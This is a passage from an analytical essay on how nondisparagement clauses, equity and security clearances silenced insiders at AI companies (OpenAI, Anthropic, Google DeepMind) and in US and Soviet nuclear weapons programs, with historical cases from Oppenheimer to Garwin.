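The agreement barred former staff from mentioning it. This made their silence especially hard to interpret, because outsiders did not know that the former staff were under a shared restriction.

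Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and said so publicly. The New York Times later reported that the equity at stake was worth about $1.7 million. He expected to lose it when he refused, but he ultimately kept it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on May 18 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The signature shows that the terms were part of the company's formal structure and not something personnel staff had devised on their own. It doesn't prove that Altman's denial was false, since executives do sign papers without reading every clause.

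Later that month OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the nondisparagement clause, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. Within weeks, current and former staff of AI companies published the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to give up such clauses altogether.

If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the number of people punished under the policy would be zero, even though it put most departing employees' savings at risk.

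### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also used nondisparagement clauses. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that the company had asked some staff to sign such agreements and keep them confidential. An Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, replied that the company had routinely put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. It had started to remove them that June.

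McCandlish added that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, an important difference from OpenAI. People who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. That left some doubt about whether it would enforce them against other criticism. A former employee who thought the company had misled investors, for instance, would have had to decide whether this counted as a safety concern.

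The Washington Post reported on November 3, 2026 that some UK staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had been hired under contracts that barred them from criticizing Google even after they left. It had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). This is good evidence that the clause exists, but a poor basis for estimating how many people it binds.

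According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), many had signed it as a condition of employment. New recruits are in a weak position to judge such a term. They don't yet know what they will learn at the company or whether they will want to criticize it, and they may already have turned down other offers.

Google staff began examining their contracts after two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One was Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) stresses that Liguori objected to existing military contracts, not to a speculative AI apocalypse.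 The contract clause that researchers are protesting would cover either kind of criticism.

Liguori spoke publicly despite the clause. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been ready to be fired for her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". A lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies could have affected her for years.

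Dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google responded that it doesn't enforce the restriction against former staff, and it dropped the post-employment ban from new hires' contracts. A spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

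Google left existing contracts unchanged, and employees want it to change those too. They have a point, because a future management might disagree with an executive's assurance and could withdraw it more easily than a contract term. Google's concession also does little for current staff, who know the most about its newest systems.

### What equity adds

Equity can discourage criticism even when its terms don't mention speech. An employee might have a grant worth $800,000 that vests over four years, with a quarter vesting after 12 months and the rest in equal monthly portions. After 30 months, $500,000 has vested and $300,000 hasn't. Resigning, or being fired for giving an interview, would normally cost the employee the unvested $300,000. Under OpenAI's old terms, an employee who resigned and refused to sign the exit agreement could have lost the whole $800,000.

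Employees often still have unvested equity after years at a company, because companies make new grants to people they want to keep. Leaving can also be expensive for people with stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Many companies give departing staff only about 90 days to buy, and the shares and the tax on them may cost more than they have saved.

A private company can usually block a sale of vested shares to an outsider or buy the shares itself, so most holders wait for a tender offer. A former employee who publicly calls the company reckless may worry about being excluded from the next one.

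A public offering eventually loosens this hold. Staff typically agree not to sell their shares during a lock-up period of about 180 days after trading begins. Former employees can then sell on the open market without the company's approval and, once they have sold, can criticize the company without any money at stake. Current employees remain subject to insider trading law and usually to company rules that limit when they can sell.

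Before the offering, however, companies have a new reason to restrict what staff say. US securities law limits how a company can promote its shares from the time it prepares its filing until some weeks after trading begins. If a regulator decides that an interview amounted to improper promotion, the company may have to delay the sale. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's shares went on sale, and Google had to add the interview to its official filing.

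These rules target promotion on the company's behalf, and an engineer who says its product might cause a catastrophe is hardly promoting its shares. But lawyers tend to advise everyone at the company to avoid reporters during this "quiet period", since a blanket rule is easier to follow than one that separates helpful remarks from unhelpful ones. Anthropic, which filed for its offering in October 2026, is subject to the same law. Its employees' silence around the offering therefore deserves less weight than usual, because legal caution could explain it even if nobody there feared management.

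The offering also requires a company to describe the main risks to its business in the filing, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. The public may therefore learn more from the company's lawyers and less from its researchers during this period.

### Why a clause that no court would uphold can still deter

Some of these restrictions might fail in court. UK law, for example, protects certain disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says. One DeepMind employee, quoted by The A.V. Club, said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Companies also copy standard clauses from old templates without much thought, so an unenforceable clause doesn't prove that a company meant to intimidate people, though it can still have that effect.

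An employee deciding whether to speak might estimate the expected cost of a lawsuit as

*q* × (*C* + *w* × *D*)

where *q* is the chance that the company sues, *C* is the legal costs that the employee can't recover, *w* is the chance of losing and *D* is the damages. If the clause is certainly void, *w* is zero, but the employee still faces *q* × *C*. With a 2% chance of a lawsuit and $200,000 in costs, that comes to $4,000. The average conceals the real worry, which is a small chance of a bill that could take someone's home. English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs, so *C* should be lower for a DeepMind employee with a strong case than for an American one, although the employee has to find the money first.

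Most employees don't know these numbers. An employee who assumes a 20% chance of a lawsuit, a 50% chance of losing it and damages of $1 million will calculate an expected cost of $140,000, or 35 times as much. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori similarly distinguished "our perception of the boundaries" from the real ones. Paying for legal advice could narrow the gap, but a cautious lawyer will seldom promise that a clause is harmless.

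The best evidence that void clauses change behavior comes from a different kind of contract, the noncompete, which forbids people to join a competitor. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara studied noncompetes in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), using a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Workers with noncompetes were less likely to change jobs even in states whose courts won't enforce them, and they often gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Those who thought they would probably be sued were more likely to have turned one down.

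The comparison with speech is imperfect. A better job benefits the worker, usually through a higher salary, while a public warning mostly benefits other people, so warnings should be easier to deter. But people who believe that millions of lives are at stake may care much less about a lawsuit than someone choosing between two employers.

Google's change of policy might allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare how often former DeepMind staff criticize the company, depending on whether they were hired shortly before or shortly after the new contracts. It would take years for enough of them to leave. If former staff believe Google's promise not to enforce the old clause, the two groups may behave alike, and researchers would then learn little about how much the clause deterred people before the promise.

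## Nuclear scientists who lost their access

Contracts and statutes set out what insiders risk by speaking. The record of nuclear weapons work is long enough to show what some insiders said in the decades after they lost access.

### Oppenheimer's secret advice

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked the scientists on its General Advisory Committee whether the US should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. None of the members present, including the chair, J. Robert Oppenheimer, supported the effort. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but warned that only the means of delivery would limit the weapon's power. Oppenheimer and five other members wrote that it "should never be produced". The other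 two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the US to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one.

Oppenheimer gave this frank advice while he had access to the country's most closely held weapons secrets. The committee wanted officials to declassify enough for a public statement. In January 1950, President Truman instead ordered work on the bomb to go ahead, and the government kept the advice secret until the 1970s. The physicist Herbert York then judged it basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

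Oppenheimer was more careful outside the committee room. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes him as taking care not to jeopardize his access to power. He declined to defend other scientists whose political reliability came under attack, and told security officials which physicists might have been Communists. According to Distillations, the sociologist Charles Thorpe criticizes him for believing, from about 1941 to 1953, that physicists should not spend their time on moral and political questions. He came closest to public dissent in July 1953, when he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the US and the Soviet Union were like two scorpions in a bottle. He asked officials to be candid about the arms race, but gave no figures because he wasn't allowed to.

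### The hearing

Five months later the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave him one evening to choose between resigning as an adviser and defending himself before a security board (Jaeggli, *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*, 2022). He chose the board and faced 24 allegations (*Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review*, Physics Today, 2026). Most concerned Communist friends and causes, and the last was that he had obstructed development of the hydrogen bomb.

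Vannevar Bush, who had run US military research during the war, objected to that last charge when he testified on April 23, 1954. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the exchange. Bush told the board that it should have sent the charges back for redrafting, because they could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions. "If you want to try that case, you can try me," he said. The chairman, Gordon Gray, pointed out that other charges had nothing to do with opinions. Bush agreed and said the board should have considered only those.

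Some of the other charges against Oppenheimer were serious. In 1943 he had lied to an army security officer about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union, partly to protect his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had relayed it. Even Henry Smyth, the only commissioner who later voted for Oppenheimer, called the lie "inexcusable".

On May 27 the board voted 2 to 1 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, though it found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) lists the majority's four grounds as disregard for the security system, susceptibility to influence, disturbing conduct over the hydrogen bomb and a lack of candor in his testimony. As evidence of susceptibility, the majority cited a letter in which he softened his testimony against the physicist Bernard Peters after colleagues protested. A scientist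 reading this could have concluded that even listening to friends was risky.

The commission upheld the result on June 29 by 4 votes to 1. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) based its decision on Oppenheimer's lies and associations, and stated that neither it nor the board had attached importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the board's third ground, his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program. The commissioners may have meant that conduct differs from opinion, but an adviser's conduct consists largely of giving opinions. An earlier commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when it already knew about Chevalier and most of the associations. The 1954 commissioners replied that the hearing had brought out new facts under oath. Still, his hydrogen bomb advice was one of the main things that had changed since 1947, and it probably contributed to the loss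 of his clearance. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022, citing the unfairness of the process (Phippen, 2023, *In the matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the day after his clearance was revoked. In an opinion excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, commissioner Eugene Zuckert explained why he had not simply let the contract lapse. He noted that Los Alamos was still sending Oppenheimer detailed reports on its weapons, and that the commission had to decide whether scientists could keep consulting him. Revoking the clearance therefore denied his colleagues his advice as well as denying him access to their work.

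### Oppenheimer's quiet years

Oppenheimer no longer had a clearance to lose, and he still had a good job. Strauss tried to remove him as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but the institute reappointed him that October. If fear of losing access had been his main restraint, he should now have spoken more freely.

After J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, Polenberg records, he called the proceedings "an abuse of the power of the state" in private but said in public only that Smyth's dissent was fair. He was afraid that scientists would leave government work in protest. "The country needs its scientists," he said. "Don't resign or quit or fuss." He did not sign the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of the danger of nuclear war. He kept lecturing and writing, mostly about science and its place in culture.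 In 1962 a friend who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether he would go through another hearing to clear his name, and he reportedly answered, "Not on your life." The government gave him its Fermi Award the following year.

The hearing plainly hurt Oppenheimer, and people who knew him thought he never recovered. But he had also never been much of a public dissenter. He had argued in secret committees, with people who had the same classified information, and losing his security clearance shut him out of those committees.

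### Did the case silence other scientists?

Kai Bird, co-author of the Oppenheimer biography *American Prometheus*, claims in Axios' *Oppenheimer revealed the human and political sides of science* (2023) that Oppenheimer's case was a warning to all scientists not to enter politics as public intellectuals. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025), the revocation of his clearance had fairly low stakes in itself, but people saw it from the start as a sign of the political dangers facing physicists.

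Many physicists protested. On June 7, 1954, after the board's vote but before the commission's, Fred Ribe, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, circulated a petition against the board's reasoning. He had 282 signatures within a day and eventually 494, including his own. The Federation of American Scientists reported that more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff had signed by late June. Another 214 scientists wrote to the commission from Argonne. These scientists depended on the commission for their jobs and clearances, and had just seen it act against the most famous physicist in the program.

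Strauss wrote back that the commission did not want "yes men", then visited Los Alamos, where scientists told him the hearing had caused a grave morale problem. Signing does not seem to have ruined careers. Jaeggli notes that Ribe later ran the fusion research division at Los Alamos and that another signer, Harold Agnew, became the laboratory's director.

Few scientists did more than protest. Some threatened to quit, but the boycott of weapons work that officials feared never happened. Scientists did boycott the University of Washington in 1955, after its president vetoed a series of lectures by Oppenheimer. Scientists also continued to dissent publicly over weapons. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries, though most of them had never worked on weapons.

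Bird's claim is therefore too broad, but the Los Alamos petition is weaker evidence of courage than the number of signatures suggests. The signers were defending a colleague, not warning anyone about the hydrogen bomb, and the commission could hardly fire half the staff of a weapons laboratory. Each signature also made the next one safer, as in Kuran's model.

Scientists also risked their colleagues' disapproval if they sided against Oppenheimer. The commission's lawyer refused to name his witnesses in advance because he expected colleagues to pressure any scientists among them. After the physicist Edward Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands, many at Los Alamos shunned him. A scientist there who privately agreed with the board may have had more reason to keep quiet than one who disagreed.

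The council of the American Physical Society warned on June 12 that an adviser who feared for his position might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Petitions can't show how many advisers did this, because advisers who shade their advice don't sign anything. To find out, a historian would have to compare the secret minutes of advisory committees from before and after 1954, and account for officials also choosing different advisers.

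### Rotblat's unexplained departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, gave up his access voluntarily. He joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned the effort, and he asked to leave.

Rotblat described his departure in "Leaving the Bomb Project", an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 1985. Security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He showed that agents had invented some of the conversations in it, and the head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared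 on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

None of Rotblat's colleagues followed him. He thought that some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some meant to wait until the war with Japan was over, and some shared his doubts but feared harming their careers.

Joseph Rotblat spoke publicly about nuclear weapons after he left the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics and in 1955 published an analysis, based partly on Japanese measurements, suggesting that a US hydrogen bomb test had produced far more fallout than official statements implied. He signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto and later helped to organize international meetings of scientists. Yet he waited four decades to publish a full account of his departure. Perhaps he felt bound by his promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, or thought that the truth would revive the accusation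 that he was a spy. As a result, the public did not learn in 1945 that a scientist had left the project because its original purpose had gone. Most of these details rely on what Rotblat remembered in his seventies.

### Sakharov's essay

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spent a decade objecting mostly through official channels. In 1958 he estimated in a Soviet journal that each megaton of nuclear testing would eventually claim about 10,000 victims. In 1961 he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume tests, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to politicians.

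In his 1968 essay "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom", Sakharov warned that nuclear war would be collective suicide and argued that the Soviet Union needed free debate. Typed copies passed from hand to hand in Moscow. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the secret weapons center where Sakharov worked, asked him to withdraw the essay, but Sakharov refused. The *New York Times* printed it that July, and officials barred Sakharov from the center.

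Sakharov returned to a physics institute in Moscow in 1969 at a much lower salary. He then took up political prisoners, emigration and censorship as well as weapons, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. Forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed a public letter against him in 1973, but the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa refused to sign, and the academy never expelled him. In January 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky for almost seven years.

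Sakharov kept the weapons secrets through all this. His memoirs refer to a decisive step in the design of the Soviet hydrogen bomb as the "Third Idea" but don't explain it. He considered himself bound by the promise of secrecy he had made to the government in 1948, even though it was now persecuting him.

Sakharov didn't need secret information to make his case. His 1968 essay cited a *Scientific American* article by two American physicists for the technical side of missile defense. His secret work mattered because it gave people a reason to trust his judgment.

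Sakharov wrote the essay while he still had access, so losing access can't explain why he began to speak. But after officials shut him out, he no longer had to consider whether each statement would risk his position as an insider.

### Gofman and Tamplin's numbers

At Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation with funding from the Atomic Energy Commission. Federal rules at the time allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rad a year, excluding medical and natural radiation. In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin told an engineering conference in San Francisco that if everyone in the country received that dose, about 16,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They soon raised the estimate to 32,000 deaths a year and asked for a tenfold cut in the limit.

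The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, disputed Gofman and Tamplin's figures. The two men said that Livermore then took away all but one of Tamplin's dozen or so staff, and that the commission later ended the funding, about $250,000 a year, for Gofman's research on chromosomes and cancer. The laboratory's managers denied punishing anyone. Neither man was dismissed outright. Gofman returned to the University of California, Berkeley, where he had kept a professorship, and Tamplin moved to an environmental group.

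Both became more outspoken as this went on. In *Poisoned Power* (1971), they called for a halt to building nuclear power plants, which goes well beyond asking for a stricter dose limit.

Outsiders could check Gofman and Tamplin's estimate because it rested on published data, including studies of atomic bomb survivors, and a National Academy of Sciences panel did so in 1972. The panel estimated that the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, or roughly a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's figure. It still agreed with them that the limit was needlessly high.

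Later research has been kinder to them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection now uses a risk of fatal cancer of roughly 5% per sievert, a unit of dose equal to 100 rad for the radiation in question. For a US population of about 200 million, the old limit would have meant

200,000,000 × 0.0017 sievert × 0.05 per sievert = 17,000 deaths a year

Their estimate of 32,000 deaths was therefore about twice today's figure, while the panel's central estimate was about a third of today's figure. All these calculations assume that risk stays proportional to dose even at very small doses, which some radiation scientists dispute. The estimated deaths would also have occurred only if the whole country had received the maximum dose, and nuclear power never exposed people to nearly that much. The commission proposed far stricter limits for reactors in 1971, though other critics had also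 been pressing for them.

### Doyle's article

James Doyle lost his job over "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", an article that appeared in the journal *Survival* in early 2013 after reviewers at Los Alamos had cleared it. He argued that nuclear deterrence was less reliable than its defenders believed and that the weapons themselves were the greater danger. A congressional staff member asked about the article within days, and the laboratory classified it only after that.

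The laboratory attributed Doyle's dismissal in July 2014 to budget cuts and denied any connection with the article. The timing makes that hard to believe, though it doesn't disprove it. Arms control groups protested. The article remained available, and officials have not said which passage was secret. The case for abolition doesn't seem to depend on that passage. Doyle continued to publish on nuclear policy, including a short book on modernizing the US arsenal.

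### What separates the quiet from the outspoken

| Insider | Public criticism before the loss | What ended | Work afterwards | Public criticism afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppenheimer | Little; frank in secret | Clearance and advisory role | Director of a research institute | Little |
| Rotblat | None | Place on the bomb project, by choice | Medical physics | Much on weapons, but no full account of leaving until 1985 |
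| Sakharov | Some, then the 1968 essay | Secret weapons work | Physics institute, then exile | Much more, on a wider range of subjects |
| Gofman and Tamplin | Radiation estimates from 1969 | Staff and funds | University; environmental group | More, and more radical |
| Doyle | Article on abolition | Job | Independent writing | Continued |

Fame doesn't explain the difference. Oppenheimer was the best known of them and said the least, while few people outside Soviet physics had heard of Sakharov before 1968. Sakharov became famous mostly by speaking out, though his fame may have protected him later, since imprisoning a Nobel laureate would have embarrassed the Soviet government.

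Having another job helped, particularly for Gofman, who had a professorship to return to. But it can't be the whole explanation either, because Oppenheimer's position in Princeton was more secure than anything Doyle had.

Whether the dispute depended on secret facts seems to matter more. Gofman and Tamplin could argue from published studies, and Doyle and Sakharov from history and politics. Oppenheimer's dispute in 1949 was partly about whether a particular design would work and how much reactor capacity it would take away from ordinary atomic bombs. The law on Restricted Data barred him from discussing either question in public, with or without a clearance. He could still have made Fermi and Rabi's moral argument without revealing anything about the design.

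The simplest explanation may be that people mostly kept behaving as they had before they lost access. Sakharov, Gofman, Tamplin and Doyle had all spoken publicly before losing theirs, so they were already willing to speak out. Oppenheimer got into trouble largely over private advice. This selection effect means that the outspoken cases can't show that losing access would make an ordinary insider speak. Rotblat is the main exception, since he left without speaking publicly and became a prominent critic about ten years later.

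Six people are also too few to separate these explanations, and they are a biased sample. Historians remember them because they were famous or because they kept talking. An engineer who lost a clearance in 1955, changed careers and never mentioned weapons again would be very hard to find. To learn how common such cases were, a researcher would have to start from the government's list of revoked clearances and trace everyone on it.

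## Nuclear scientists who dissented from inside

Some scientists criticized nuclear policy in public for years and kept their clearances, but this was rare at first. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, recalled that in the late 1950s and early 1960s hardly any scientist who saw classified information through government work spoke publicly about security matters. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy*, he dated the change to the Senate hearings on the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Even then he had "vague qualms" about testifying, although he agreed with the administration and it had asked him to testify.

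### Bethe and the burned magazines

Hans Bethe spoke out much earlier. In January 1950, when President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, Bethe was a professor at Cornell University and still consulted for Los Alamos. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe (1950) set out to discuss the weapon's scientific, moral and political sides and to correct technical misconceptions. He wanted the country to reconsider Truman's decision.

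*Scientific American* had already printed part of its April issue when the Atomic Energy Commission sent a telegram forbidding publication of Bethe's article. The commission had seen a draft he had circulated among colleagues. The historian Alfred McCoy, writing in *Scientific American*, recounts that the editor, Gerard Piel, asked for specific objections, and the commission replied that any details could compromise national security. It eventually let the article appear with some deletions, and 3,000 printed copies were incinerated. Piel feared someone would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, so he took it to the *New York Times* first.

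According to Piel, the deleted statements included information that others had already published. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that the commission had also ordered its own scientists not to discuss unclassified technical aspects of the bomb. The commission seems to have worried about who was speaking, because if Bethe repeated a published guess, he would confirm it. The deletions therefore affected technical corrections that few others could make, but not the moral argument that anyone could make.

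Bethe kept his access. After the Korean War began, he went back to Los Alamos and worked on the hydrogen bomb himself, and he advised the government on nuclear weapons for many years. But when Piel agreed to advise a journal of the Public Health Service, the FBI judged him disloyal, and he had to clear his name before a loyalty board.

The government needed Bethe's physics more than Piel's editing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it had needed Oppenheimer too. Oppenheimer's opponents could use his Communist associations and his lie to a security officer against him, so they didn't have to rely on his opinions.

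### The argument about decoys

Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the committee and its staff existed mainly to give the president independent advice, as a check on agencies that promoted their own projects. They helped dissuade Eisenhower and Kennedy from building a defense against ballistic missiles.

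Under Lyndon Johnson, the advisers lost the argument over missile defense. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara invited the past science advisers and the past and current directors of defense research to tell Johnson what they thought of it. All of them opposed it except John Foster, the current director. In September 1967 McNamara nonetheless announced a "light" system against Chinese missiles. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that his speech named seven of these men as opponents of a heavier system against Soviet missiles. He did not mention that all but Foster had opposed the light system too, and listeners couldn't have known this because the advice was confidential.

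Bethe and a few other advisers then took the dispute to Congress and the public because they were no longer winning it in private. Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, told The Harvard Crimson that after Johnson became estranged from his scientists "it became necessary to take the battle elsewhere".

In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. One of their main points was that a cheap decoy can protect an expensive warhead. A missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere. A light balloon released at the same speed follows the same path, because gravity accelerates both equally and there is almost no air to slow them. If the attacker releases many balloons and hides the warhead in one of them, the defender's radar shows many similar objects,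 and the defender has to shoot at all of them or guess.

The objects separate only when they reach thicker air, which slows each of them by

ρ*v*² ÷ 2β

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the object's speed and β is its mass divided by its effective area. Suppose, with round numbers of the right general size, that β is 3,000 kilograms per square meter for the warhead and 1 for the balloon, and that both travel at 7 kilometers per second. At an altitude of 100 kilometers, where a cubic meter of air weighs about half a milligram, the balloon loses about 14 meters per second of speed every second and the warhead about 0.005. Radar can soon tell them apart. But a warhead coming down at 25 degrees will reach the ground in a little over half a minute, and an interceptor launched that late can protect only a small area around its base.

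Bethe and Garwin also described clouds of fine wire that reflect radar, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would blind it. They thought countries able to build long-range missiles, including China, could manage some of these measures.

Their argument about decoys is stronger for cities than for missile silos. A hardened silo can survive a nearby nuclear explosion that would wreck a city, so its defenders can wait longer for the atmosphere to separate the decoys from the warheads. President Nixon's version of the system, Safeguard, announced in March 1969, moved the defenses from cities to missile bases, though mainly because suburban residents objected to having nuclear weapons nearby.

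In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin (2022) called the 1968 article a "physics-based public summary" of work that he and Bethe had done on the committee's panels since 1957. They could publish it because the argument needed no secret numbers. The behavior of balloons in a vacuum follows from textbook physics, and McNamara had publicly described the planned system.

A secret letter from December 1969 suggests what critics with security clearances had to leave out. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who chaired the committee's panel on strategic weapons, wrote that the Soviet Union had about 240 warheads able to destroy a US missile silo, and that the Army had based its analysis on 1,500 by mid-1974. Against 1,500, the first phase of Safeguard would save at most 20 more American missiles. Drell concluded that defending silos could not by itself justify spending another $1 billion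 on that phase.

Lynn (1970), in *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*, summarized the letter for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and called it "a troubling straw in the wind". Lynn did not dispute the technical arguments, but he worried that the Army was talking down Safeguard to promote its own alternatives, which would help the program's opponents. Bethe and Garwin could tell the public that missile defense was a poor idea in general, but no one with a clearance could lawfully reveal the figure of 20 missiles, which would have shown how poor this particular system was.

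Officials could also misdescribe advice that nobody outside government had read. Foster cited a report by another advisory group, the O'Neill committee, as support for Safeguard. Drell, who had served on the committee, objected that Foster was crediting it with recommendations that "in fact we did not make". An adviser in that position who says nothing in public appears to endorse the policy.

The administration had scientists on its side too. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, gave a Senate subcommittee a list of eight, and the subcommittee invited four of them. Three testified for Safeguard but, according to Primack and von Hippel, did not try to rebut the technical objections. The fourth, Detlev Bronk, declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". Primack and von Hippel were not neutral, since they wanted more scientists to speak out, but readers can check their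 account against the public record of the hearings.

### Garwin and the end of the science committee

Garwin's other well-known dispute was about a supersonic airliner that the government was paying to develop. No one thought the plane could cause a catastrophe, but the dispute tested how far a confidential adviser could go in public. In 1969 Garwin led a review of the plane for Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge. The review recommended against continuing the project, and the White House kept it secret while it went on asking Congress for money. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical. Primack and von Hippel thought he meant to deceive Representative Henry Reuss, who had been pursuing the matter.

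Garwin testified against the plane that spring, using public information and not revealing the report. He told Congress that the plane would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The White House did not release the report until that August, after two environmentalists had sued for it with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union.

Garwin could do this because his salary came from IBM, which had agreed in 1952 to let him spend a third of his time advising the government. The White House also kept using him. In late August 1971, more than a year after his testimony, he and Drell gave Kissinger a secret briefing in favor of a new kind of spy satellite, and Kissinger approved it in September.

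In the fall of 1972, members of the science committee met to discuss how to improve their relations with the president and learned that this would be their last meeting. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told Guyford Stever, the head of the National Science Foundation, who had arrived late. The White House announced the decision on January 26, 1973.

Accounts differ on how much dissent contributed to Nixon's abolition of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* says it was "probably in significant part" because Garwin spoke publicly about missile defense and the supersonic airliner. Garwin himself wrote only that the airliner report "may have contributed". The official explanation, reported in Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*, was that government agencies had become skilled enough to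 coordinate their own research.

Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, accepted that public dissent was an immediate reason but thought it "simplistic" to blame the decision entirely on missile defense. The National Security Council had grown since 1961 and taken over the questions that the committee had built its reputation on. The science advisers had meanwhile moved into subjects such as food and the environment, where technical analysis could settle fewer questions, and the Vietnam War had damaged their relations with the White House. The reorganization also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which had not campaigned against the president's programs.

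These reasons explain fairly well why Nixon closed the science office, but they explain less well why he refused to have any such committee. When Stever told two senior officials that the government would still need something like it, they said that would not happen, and he found that the committee's very name was "anathema to the White House". A part-time committee can't have cost much. Anger at its members' dissent was probably the deciding reason for ending it, even if the office would have closed anyway.

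Garwin kept his job and his clearance and continued to advise the government. President Obama gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2016 (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel 2025). Some of the colleagues who lost their seats had never criticized anything in public. A scientist with a secure job may still hesitate to speak if colleagues will suffer for it.

### Two reports from one laboratory

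Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt had less protection than Bethe or Garwin, because they worked full time at Livermore. Both physicists supplied affidavits supporting *The Progressive* in 1979, when the government tried to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. In the 1980s they questioned whether the US needed to keep exploding nuclear weapons to be sure they worked.

The Reagan administration argued that keeping nuclear weapons reliable required testing them, and so opposed a complete test ban. On March 30, 1987, six members of Congress asked Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, to have Kidder review the evidence independently. They reminded Batzel that the House Armed Services Committee did not want laboratory employees discouraged from answering Congress's questions.

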